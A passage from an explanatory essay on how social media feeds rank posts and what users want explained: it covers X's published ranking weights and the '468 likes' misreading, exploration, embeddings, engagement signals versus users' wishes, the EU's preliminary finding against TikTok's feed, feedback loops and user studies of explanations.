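Some rankings are less close. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for some original posts whose author and viewer follow each other, which raises it from 5 to 20. If A qualified, its score would rise to 0.2166. The explanation "This is first because you and the author follow each other" would then be short and honest. A would lose without the bonus, and with the bonus applied to A, B could catch up only if B's predicted chance of a reply more than tripled. A short reason can be honest when small errors in the predictions would not change the outcome, and a platform could check for that before showing one.

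### When part of the answer is chance

Recommender systems also show some posts whose appeal is still uncertain in order to learn about them, a practice called exploration. A model learns only from posts that people have seen, so if it wrongly gives a new post a low score and nobody sees it, the model will have no data to correct the mistake. Exploration somewhat lowers the expected quality of the feed today.

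X's August code can raise the score of one eligible post to about that of the 15th or 16th place in the feed if the post has been seen fewer than 1,000 times and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the post must be less than 24 hours old and that some settings depend on which experiment a user is in. By December, as Mick reads the code, authors with up to 50,000 followers qualified, the boost lasted for a post's first two hours or 200 views, and X tried the post only on people who read its language.

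None of this requires a random draw, but the code includes an optional mode, off by default, that uses one. It is called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose one new post has 2 likes from 20 showings and another has 12 from 200. The first has the higher rate, 10% against 6%, but that rate is less certain because it comes from only 20 showings. For each post, the bandit draws a like rate at random from the range that the post's record makes plausible, then picks the post with the higher draw. It might draw 4% and 6% on one request and choose the second post, then draw 13% and 7% on the next and choose the first. A complete explanation of why Maya got one post rather than the other would include the random draw.

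X can also hold back posts arbitrarily. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a calculation that assigns every pair of post and viewer to one of 100 groups, so that X can withhold some groups for an experiment. The same pair always gets the same group, but the group is no more a reason to withhold a post than a coin toss would be. The published share withheld is zero. If X raised it to 1%, Maya would miss about one post in a hundred because of a group number that has nothing to do with her or the post.

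Exploration is one of the easier things to explain. "We are trying out this new post on a few people" is short, and the platform knows when it is true. It would also keep Maya from concluding that the system had detected some interest of hers. If the platform listed her supposed interests instead, it would be inventing a personal reason for something that was partly an experiment.

### How people read a percentage

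A platform could show Maya just the number instead of choosing a reason. Weather forecasters have done this for decades, with mixed results. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether such a forecast means rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and most people there who picked a worst interpretation picked this one. The most common choice in Europe was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Some people gave their own interpretations, such as that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Years of seeing such forecasts helped only slightly. In *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*,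 Begley reports a similar finding from the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who studied 450 American college students and says that only about half of the population knows the correct meaning.

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the forecast more than the public, because a bare percentage doesn't state the group it refers to. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac, an antidepressant. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have a problem, but many of them thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

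Misreading a number doesn't always lead to bad decisions. In the five-city survey, people who understood the forecast correctly would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area. LeClerc, in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites research in which people without training made good use of probabilities in forecasts. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can act on a percentage, but weaker evidence that one would help Maya, who has no similar decision to make and wants to know how the post in front of her got there.

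A user who sees "A 5% chance that you will like this" could misread it to mean that 5% of viewers liked the post, or that the system rates the post 5 out of 100. The second reading would make the top post in her feed look like a terrible choice, although 5% is a high chance in most feeds. In moderation, an author who learns that a post is "70% likely to be hate speech" might think that the number measures how hateful the post is.

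As a remedy, Gigerenzer and colleagues propose naming the group. A forecaster can say "on 3 out of 10 days like tomorrow". Similarly, a platform could say "out of 100 posts like this shown to people like you, about 5 get a like". That is clearer, but the platform would have trouble explaining "like this" and "like you", because the model did not sort people and posts into named groups. If the model is calibrated, the platform can safely say that 5% of all showings with this estimate end in a like, but those showings may have nothing else in common.

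### One report and 468 likes

People who read ranking code can also mistake probabilities for counts. After X published its ranking weights on 13 August 2026, many users repeated the claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. That number comes from dividing the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5.

X's own files contributed to the mistake. The code's introductory file had given the correct formula since at least May, but without the weights. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to values with names such as "REPORT_WEIGHT" in a file that X had left out. The names included the action but not its probability, so once X supplied the values, anyone who looked only at the list saw "report" next to a large negative number. On the day of the release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that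 "One report can destroy your entire post." Social Media Today relayed an account that described the weights as points "per action".

According to Antipov, X's developers added a long comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. They explained that the weights apply to probabilities, not counts, and that a report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. Antipov's article explains this well, but its headline says copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like.

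The same confusion had arisen in 2023, when Twitter published its earlier formula. CSMaP wrote that, taken at face value, the formula made a like worth half a retweet. In a post reproduced in the same article, Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found the formula, notes that each term is a predicted probability.

The formula has no place for 468 likes, because its one viewer can like a post only once and the like term can never exceed 0.5. Post B happens to have a chance of a like exactly 1,000 times its chance of a report:

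- Likes add 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0250.
- Reports subtract 234 × 0.00005 = 0.0117.

The risk of a report therefore takes away a little less than half of what the chance of a like adds. The correct use of the 468 ratio is to compare changes in the two probabilities for the same viewer. If Maya's chance of reporting a post rises by 1 in 100,000, her chance of liking it must rise by 468 in 100,000, or about half a percentage point, to offset this. Even this ratio is temporary, since the same division gives about 330 with the weight of a like that Mick found in December.

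People who worried about reports were partly right, since even a small probability of a report can lower a post's score a lot at this weight. B's likes and replies together add 0.085, and a report probability of about one in 2,750 would cancel that. X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so if B's score fell below zero, B would rank below every post whose score was positive to begin with.

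Maya can't learn from the formula what happens to a post after someone actually reports it. According to Antipov's account of X's comment, a report mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave like the person who made it, and it counts toward ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less influence than its size suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* draws a more cautious conclusion, because coordinated reports could still affect moderation or the training of the model, which the formula doesn't cover. An actual report might hurt a post less than 468 likes would help it, or more, depending on how much it changes the predictions for people who haven't seen the post yet.

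## Why models that learn from behaviour have reasons without names

The model estimated that Maya had a one in 10,000 chance of reporting post A and a one in 20,000 chance of reporting post B. An engineer with full access to the system could show her every calculation behind these estimates and still be unable to say in words why they differ, because most of the quantities in the calculations were learned in training and have no names.

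### From a log of actions to numbers without labels

An invented example, adapted from Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, shows what a training program can extract from a log of users' actions. Three people have reacted to some videos, and the log records 0 for a skip, 1 for a like and 2 for a love.

| | Comic sketch | Tax guide | Funny science lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
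| Lena | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maya | 1 | 1 | not yet shown |

A method called matrix factorisation looks for a short list of numbers for each person and each video. These lists are simple embeddings, and the same multiplying and adding as in X's search for candidates should give the recorded reaction. The program starts with random numbers and changes them slightly, many times over, until the results fit the log. Two numbers per list are enough here, and these are two of the solutions it could reach:

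| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Lena | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Maya | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Comic sketch | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Tax guide | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Funny science lesson | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both solutions reproduce the log exactly, and both predict that Maya will love the science lesson (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 in the first, 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 in the second). In the first solution, a person could label the two entries "funny" and "informative". In the second, the first entry is closer to general appeal, and the second measures how much funnier than informative something is. Infinitely many other solutions mix the two qualities in proportions that have no name. All of these solutions make the same predictions, so the log can't be used to pick out the one that people would find easiest to describe.

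Real logs are noisy and mostly empty, and real models use hundreds or thousands of such entries, but the method still works well. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the best predictions. According to Narayanan, all the leading contestants used matrix factorisation. The method ignored what the films were about, but with enough ratings it can identify genres, which it labels only with meaningless identifiers. He adds that people find it unsatisfying to hear that they will like a film without hearing why, which is a good reason for Netflix to label its recommendations with phrases such as "feel-good comedy dramas".

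Netflix had about 18,000 titles at the time. Social media platforms have billions of posts, for which the original method takes too much computation, so they usually train neural networks to produce the embeddings. The networks add many more steps between the log and the numbers, and they don't label the numbers.

A hand-written feature, such as "the user follows the author", has a meaning that an engineer chose before training began. Maya can check whether it is true, and she can change it by unfollowing the author. But if the 37th entry of her embedding is −0.42, no engineer chose what that entry should measure, and she has nothing to check it against. It may also measure something else after the next retraining.

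Sometimes a model learns a quantity that matches a named category, such as race, and the match is unwelcome. Black Netflix users complained that the service showed them thumbnails of minor Black characters, apparently because the users were Black. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users for their race. Narayanan argues that both can be true, because viewing habits partly reflect race and a model can reconstruct something like the category from them. Netflix's reply was accurate about the model's inputs but didn't explain the thumbnails.

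### Models that work from the history itself

An embedding compresses everything Maya has done into one list of numbers. A sequence model keeps her actions separate and in order, and processes them again for each prediction. X's current ranking model, the transformer adapted from Grok, is a sequence model.

A transformer first turns each past action into a list of numbers that combines the post, its author and what the user did. It then scores how relevant each action is to the candidate post and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose Maya liked a photo of a bicycle, replied to a post about a rail strike and watched a cooking video, and the candidate is about a new cycle lane. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model blends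 the three lists in these proportions and passes the blend to the next layer, which repeats the process with different internal numbers. After the last layer, the model produces the probabilities of a like, a reply and so on.

"Because you liked a photo of a bicycle" would be a short explanation based on the item with the largest share, and Maya would recognise it, as she would everything in her history. But a share only measures how much of a list went into the blend. It does not show whether the photo raised or lowered the chance of a like, or which aspect of it mattered (the bicycle, the photographer, the time of day). From the second layer on, the model blends lists that are already blends. Although the inputs have names, the results of this blending have none unless someone uses separate methods to interpret them.

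### Reasons that lie with other people

In the example with three videos, Maya's predicted reaction to the science lesson depends on Lena, whom Maya may never have heard of. If Lena had skipped the lesson, its list in the first solution would be (1, 0) and Maya's predicted score would drop from 2 to 1. A complete answer to "why am I seeing this?" would be that Omar and Lena both liked the lesson, and that Maya shares Omar's taste for sketches and Lena's for tax guides. That answer would also tell Maya what two other people watch.

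Early recommender systems gave this kind of reason in a harmless form. Amazon's "customers who bought this also bought that" both described the method and explained the result, without identifying any customer. Today's models draw on a much larger group with no clear boundary. Millions of people each changed Maya's prediction slightly, by different amounts, through the same set of internal numbers. A list of them would be unreadable even if it were lawful to print.

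The group of users behind a recommendation can be small enough for privacy to matter when the interest is unusual. Narayanan praises TikTok for finding him videos about restaurants in Princeton, New Jersey, a subject too small to support an account of its own. If a platform explained a similarly narrow recommendation by saying that four people nearby with an interest in the same illness had watched the video, a neighbour might well guess who they were.

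Privacy also limits what a platform can publish about the model as a whole. In his Knight First Amendment Institute post on the code Twitter published in 2023, Narayanan writes that the company couldn't release its trained models, or the data needed to train them, without violating users' privacy. He regards this as an inherent limit on what published code can explain.

A sequence model has the same problem even though it works from Maya's own history, because training on everyone's histories determined what it infers from hers.

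### What people do and what they want

Even a full account of the behaviour behind a prediction might be wrong about what Maya wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill it, thinking the guest loves crisps, but the guest might be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

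They turn this into a mathematical model of a person with two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. The reflective self gets a say only when the impulsive one isn't tempted, and the model treats its preferences as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
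- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- *p* is the chance that an item is tempting enough to make the person continue automatically.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps the session going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, which are worth nothing to the reflective self and cost *W* each. So, for anyone who opens the app at all,

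average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, two changes to a feed can look identical to the platform:

| | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 8 |
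| Posts that are harder to resist | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |

Sessions grow from five items to eight in both cases, but the user gains from one change and loses from the other. The platform observes only the session length. If it keeps making posts harder to resist, sessions grow until *p* reaches about 0.83, where they average ten items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app, which a platform that took long sessions as a sign of happiness would not expect.

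In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the more tempting posts are also somewhat more valuable, and longer sessions then benefit the user up to a point and harm the user after it. Their work is theoretical and uses no data from real users, so it can't show how often platforms make this mistake. It does show that a platform can make the mistake even when it is trying only to make its users better off.

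Platforms rely on the signals most open to this problem. Researchers at YouTube wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on completed watches rather than thumbs up or survey answers because completed watches were orders of magnitude more common. Narayanan observes that such signals capture quick, automatic reactions, including prejudiced ones. In his example, a TikTok user swipes past a female doctor's reminder to get a flu shot because she doesn't look like a stereotypical doctor. The log records a lack of interest. If the platform later shows that user fewer videos by women in medicine, the explanation "based on what you watch" will be accurate, but the user might be dismayed to learn that it refers to reactions like this one.

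Users' survey answers can contradict their clicks. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be rated bad. It trained a model on the answers to demote such posts. The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one. Facebook also found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year.

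### TikTok and the meaning of a repeated view

This problem became a legal one on 6 November 2026, when the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok may have broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms. The Commission objects to the feed's "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches some videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

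The accusation concerns how the system interprets views. In the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission writes that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system interprets this "as positive signs of interest and recommends more of the same". A person with an eating disorder may repeatedly watch such videos to the end while wishing the videos would stop. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, *p* is high for that person, and the system can't use viewing time to distinguish this from pleasure. The Commission also found that viewing time can outweigh a user's explicit request to see less.

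Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because the harm they allege comes from repetition. One official said that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This makes sense because investigators can establish a pattern by watching what the feed does.

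TikTok rejects the findings. In a response carried by AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), the company calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" but doesn't identify the inaccuracies. It says that the statements distort the platform's architecture and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply before the Commission reaches a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

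According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok accepts in its 2025 risk assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video is within the rules. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, but doesn't state in the assessment how much repetition they allow. As evidence that the remaining risk is moderate, it cites how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos TikTok does not remove, so these figures don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The dispute is therefore mainly about how far viewing narrows the feed and whether TikTok's remedies work.

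Some TikTok users may have ended up in a rabbit hole partly for a reason unrelated to their interests. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that the company had put about 10% of its users in a control group that did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. For these users, "Because you watched similar videos" would have been an incomplete explanation.

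The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as an indicator. If TikTok did so, it would have far less data per user, but more of its reasons would be ones that users had stated.

### Values that moved from code into data

When engineers wrote ranking rules by hand, a reader could find the platform's values in the code. EdgeRank ranked photos above text because someone at Facebook had decided that it should. A learned model can also rank photos above text without anyone deciding that it should, if photos got more likes in the logged data it learned from.

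Gregor Wiedemann criticises X's 2026 model on these grounds. In comments published in January by his institute, Leibniz-HBI, he says that a preference for Elon Musk's posts was visible in earlier versions of the code, but that any such bias is now in the trained model, which has learned that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are likely to interest other people. He argues that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of those reactions through insults and disinformation, so Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the algorithm, because the model "has learned that anger keeps people on the platform".

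The mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann cites no test of the model, and he could hardly have run one, since X has not released it. The negative weights on blocks and reports also work against some angry posts. The weights that X has since published show that it values replies over likes, but the model learned from users which posts draw replies, and that is not written anywhere in the code.

Narayanan argues more generally that data matters much more than code. He writes that two models trained on the same data by different methods will usually behave more alike than two models trained by the same method on different data, because the patterns that drive recommendations are in the data. He gives no measurements, but the three-video example fits this claim. Switching the method from the first solution to the second changed every list but none of the predictions, while changing one of Lena's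 reactions changed what Maya would see.

This makes it hard to answer an author who asks why calm posts do worse than furious ones. The nearest thing to a reason is that, over many millions of showings, people replied less to posts in the same region of the embeddings. That region is not a category, and there is no rule against calm posts. Users' prejudices can enter the model in the same way. If people engage less with posts by a certain group, the model may learn to show that group's posts less often, without anyone at the company choosing this or necessarily knowing about it.

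Facebook is still responsible for much of how its feed ranks posts, because it chose engagement as the goal. Its 2018 formula gave a share 30 times the weight of a like, and the company found in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation. In 2020 it cut the weight to 1.5 times that of a like. Comments kept a high weight, which probably rewarded divisive posts. The formula also had a separate adjustment for closeness to the poster, although the model could have learned from the log how much each user cared about friends. Narayanan interprets this adjustment as a deliberate push against the logic of engagement. It is also one of the few parts of the formula that Facebook could have explained in one sentence, by saying that it wanted people to see more from friends and family.

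### How the feed and its users change each other

The log reflects both what people are like and what the platform showed them. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. Unlike a forecast of rain, a prediction that Maya likes cycling videos can affect what it predicts, because the platform responds by showing her more of them.

Suppose Maya finishes 50% of the cycling videos she sees and 40% of the cooking videos. The platform starts with equal numbers of each, and every week it divides her feed in proportion to how many of each she finished the week before. After one week cycling gets 56% of the feed, because she finished five cycling videos for every four cooking videos. After two weeks it gets 61%, and after ten weeks 90%, although her tastes have not changed. No platform uses a rule this crude, and exploration and limits on repetition slow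 such drift, but the example shows how a slight preference can produce a viewing record dominated by one subject.

In week ten, the explanation "You are seeing this because you watch a lot of cycling videos" would be true but circular, since Maya watches so many because the platform shows her so many. Retraining on the new data wouldn't reveal the problem. If the feed reached 100% cycling, every video she finished would be about cycling and the rule would keep the feed as it was, even though she would still finish two in five cooking videos if she got any. Researchers call such a point stable, which means only that the system's behaviour fits the data it generates.

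People often argue about whether the algorithm or its users are to blame for rabbit holes on YouTube. Narayanan thinks the two produce them together, and that researchers are nowhere near able to fully observe and explain the feedback loops between them. An explanation that attributes everything to Maya's past behaviour therefore assumes an answer to an unsettled question.

Users also change their behaviour on purpose. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. Half were told they would get personal recommendations at the end, and half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, some participants were also told that the algorithm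 would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and some nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed.

Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the system faster. People who thought that listening time mattered varied it more from song to song, as the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

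Cen and colleagues doubt that the results are explained by participants trying to please the experimenters, partly because people who expected recommendations also clicked more on the player's other controls, which were not mentioned in the instructions. A ten-minute session with an unfamiliar music player is quite different from years on a social media feed. But in a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants reported that they also adjust their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they are shown. Some keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like for fear of getting too many of them.

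Whether a user presses "like" depends partly on what they think it will do. If a platform tells Maya "you are seeing this because you watched similar videos to the end", she may start closing videos early, including ones she enjoys. The explanation was accurate when she read it, but her reaction makes it less accurate. If millions of users do the same, an early exit no longer means what it did in the model's training data.

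### Explanations as instructions for gaming

Narayanan pointed out that because Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large weight to predicted negative feedback, users could improve their feeds by spending some time telling Twitter what they didn't want. This explanation invites people to manipulate the system, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that. Maya knows her own tastes better than the model does, and if she gets them wrong, her own feed gets worse.

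Authors who manipulate the system affect other people's feeds. A former social media producer for Fox News said that the company deliberately posted divisive content to attract comments, which Facebook's formula rewarded. Platforms cite such gaming as a reason for secrecy, particularly about the models that detect spam and rule-breaking. According to Martin, European Commission officials similarly would not describe their specific tests of TikTok because platforms could learn to game them.

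Narayanan doesn't accept gaming as an argument against transparency in principle, since platforms can detect it and make their algorithms harder to exploit. He concedes that this takes engineers, and Twitter had just let many of them go. The argument for secrecy is also stronger for some explanations than for others. A spammer could work out a spam detector's exact cut-off by collecting the explanations for many rejected posts, then write posts that stay just below it. Telling Maya that her viewing time is filling her feed with diet videos would hardly help a spammer.

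## What users want to know when they question a result

"Why am I seeing this?" can mean several different questions. Suppose Maya's feed opens with a video of a man restoring a rusty axe. She may want to know why she got this instead of her sister's holiday photos, or what the platform knows about her that led to it. She may be asking who decided she should see it and who profits, whether the system treats people fairly, or how to stop the axe videos. If she posts something and gets no response, she will want to know why nobody saw it. An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others, and a predicted probability is rarely more than part of any answer.

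### Why this rather than something else?

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. He concludes that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, they expect one or two causes rather than all of them, and they fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows.

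A contrastive question has the form "why P rather than Q?" Miller calls Q, which did not happen, the foil. In his example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

The answer to Maya's question about the axe video also depends on the foil. If she means "rather than the next post down", the platform can compare two scores. If she means "when Omar gets recipes", the answer is how her history differs from Omar's, which might reveal what Omar watches. If she means "when I never got these last month", the cause could be something she watched recently, a retrained model or a change in the weights. If she means "rather than my sister's photos", there may be no probabilities to compare, because the candidate search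 may have missed the photos or a filter may have removed them before scoring.

A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one because the answer can leave out everything the two cases share. Posts A and B went through the same stages and the same weights, so only their predictions need explaining. But people seldom state the foil, the case they are comparing against. Miller suggests that a system could assume the foil is the normal case and answer "why this rather than what you usually see?"

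Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people ask some questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) records Temple's objection that "why P rather than Q?" just asks why "P and not Q" is true. Temple may be right logically, but a user who asks about two posts still has little use for an account of what the posts have in common.

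Miller's claim that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do is harder to apply to feeds. He imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Explaining why most students got that mark would be better, and explaining why she got it would be better still. Like the class average, the statement "About 5% of showings with this estimate end in a like" places Maya's case among others without giving a cause.

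In a feed, however, the estimate is itself a cause of the ranking. Post B outranked post A because of its predicted chances of a reply and a report. Another of Miller's examples fits feeds better. If all the balls in a bag are red, that explains why someone who reached in drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red. Similarly, the probabilities explain why the system put B first, but not why the model made those estimates about Maya. Miller's claim therefore holds for feeds only once the user asks about the estimates themselves.

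Most of the experiments Miller reviews used short stories about accidents, illnesses and people's actions, so they are indirect evidence about feeds. For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 Facebook users who spent at least two hours a day on the site. Most were students, and all but three were aged 30 or under. The interviews probably took place around 2022, since that is when the researchers consulted the web pages they cite.

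The participants mostly wanted an explanation when they came across something unfamiliar. Miller's account predicts this, because surprise implies that the person expected something else. They were also curious about posts that matched their interests, but less urgently. They asked for short answers without technical language. One person's example of a good answer was that Facebook had suggested a group because the user belonged to a similar one with eight of the same members. Some wanted explanations only on request. Miller likewise warns that explaining every decision becomes distracting as people learn how a system behaves.

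This is weak evidence for any particular format. Few participants had used such explanations, so the interviewers asked them to imagine some and gave examples from shopping and film sites, such as "frequently watched movies". People who have just heard a three-word reason may well ask for something similar. The finding about surprise is more reliable because participants described their own experiences.

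### What does the platform know about me?

*This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022) reports two studies for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, on what ordinary users would want in a report about a platform's recommendations. In the first, 30 people each sorted 14 cards with possible topics from most to least important, sketched a report and commented on extracts from real privacy policies. In the second, 16 of them tried mock-ups of four pages from an invented platform.

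The participants cared most about what personal data the platform collects and how it uses the data to choose posts. They accepted that a platform would use information they had given it, but wanted reasons for anything it had inferred. They also wanted to know what data came from outside the platform, who else received their data, and what they could change. One didn't mind a platform tracking what they did while logged in, but objected to it tracking them elsewhere. Some of the Facebook users Haque and colleagues interviewed had the same worry. One could not understand how the site could show them things they had only thought about or discussed with a friend.

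A satisfying answer to this question would list what the platform recorded, where each item came from and what the platform inferred from it. A predicted probability contains none of this, and nobody can work back from "5%" to the viewing history behind it. Luria's participants also showed limited interest in numbers about themselves. One participant did not know what they would do with a mock-up's count of the user's posts and conversations. Participants responded much better to worked examples, such as a sentence saying that someone who searches for mountain bikes may later see an advertisement for sports equipment.

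None of these favourite topics is a "why this rather than that?" question, which limits how far Miller's account applies. The results may differ from Haque and colleagues' partly because Luria asked people to plan a report about a whole system, while Haque and colleagues' participants were recalling posts that had startled them. It would make sense for people to ask contrastive questions about a surprising post and plain ones about the company that showed it.

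Luria presents the work as design research, which looks for ideas worth developing and does not test hypotheses. The participants were also not typical of the public. All 30 came from an online research panel, 25 had a degree, and 20 leaned left politically.

### Who decided, is it fair, and how do I stop it?

Luria's participants cared little about learning a recommender system's goals or who benefits from it, but only because they thought they already knew. One said, "It's the advertisers and [platform], so I don't care." They disliked statements that a platform collects data to improve their experience, and responded better when it admitted that it needed to make money. To answer "who decided, and for whose benefit?" convincingly, a platform would therefore need to name a decision and explain its own interest in it. For example, Facebook could say what it hoped to gain in 2018 by giving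 shares so much more weight than likes. The weights contain some information about what the company wanted Maya to do, but the probabilities only estimate what she will do.

Users who ask whether a result is fair want a justification, which Miller distinguishes from an explanation. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how the system reached it. A predicted probability can be accurate without justifying the result. If a model correctly predicts users' prejudice against women doctors, for instance, a woman who posts medical advice could reasonably call the result unfair. To answer her, the platform would have to compare how it treats different groups, which a single user's probability cannot show, and defend the rule that causes any difference.

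Luria's studies are weak evidence on how much people care about fairness, because each participant first did a warm-up exercise meant partly to move the discussion from whether a platform should use an algorithm to how it should report on one. Other evidence suggests that many people doubt platforms are even-handed. In June 2020, Pew Research Center (2020) found that 37% of American adults thought it very likely, and 36% somewhat likely, that social media sites intentionally censor political views they object to.

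The person who wants the axe videos to stop needs an instruction and some assurance that it will work. One of Haque and colleagues' participants felt uncomfortable because Facebook kept showing them slightly adult videos after they had watched one. The participant asked for a reason, but a reason alone probably would not have been much comfort. Luria's participants wanted to know what they couldn't change as much as what they could. They tended to skip a written description of how recommendations work and go straight to a feature that let them alter some of an imaginary user's data and watch the recommendations change. A probability helps here only if the platform also tells users how to lower it, such as by unfollowing an account or clearing part of their viewing history.

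### Before users knew that feeds were ranked

People can ask these questions only if they know that a system is choosing for them, and many once didn't. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know that the site filtered their feed. They built a tool called FeedVis that showed each participant what the feed would contain without filtering.

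Until then, some of these users had blamed themselves for missing posts, thinking they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely, according to Jezebel's *Many, many Facebook users still don't know*. Others thought that friends had stopped sharing with them. The paper's title comes from a participant who had never seen any posts from a certain friend and had concluded that the two of them weren't close.

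Participants were most upset to find that the feed had left out close friends and family, but by the end of the study most were satisfied with what it showed them. When Eslami and colleagues contacted them again two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as they had been before learning about the algorithm. They also used the site more actively and felt more in control of it. These participants benefited from learning that a ranking system existed, even without an explanation of particular results.

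Luria's participants, who knew about ranking, were not much concerned about posts that a platform hid from them. Users who were upset about missing posts from relatives may have reacted differently because they had a specific alternative to compare with their feed, such as a list of a sister's missing posts. Luria's participants had an abstract question on a card, "What content do I not see?"

Awareness has since become common, and researchers now study folk theories, users' informal beliefs about how an algorithm works. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, to which Michael DeVito has been a leading contributor. Some folk theories are little more than knowing that an algorithm exists, while others describe a whole mechanism. People build them from their own experience and from what others tell them.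 They may hold conflicting theories, or keep one after seeing evidence against it in their feed. The theories often include beliefs about motives, such as that the platform's goals conflict with the user's. Early studies also recorded users resisting the replacement of chronological feeds because they feared that ranking would make things worse.

Most of this research examines what people believe and how their beliefs affect them, without checking whether they are right. Popowski and colleagues did check, in an experiment that measured how well 1,250 people could predict a feed's ranking. But for someone whose post has just failed, finding out what went wrong is more pressing than predicting the next ranking.

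### Why did nobody see my post?

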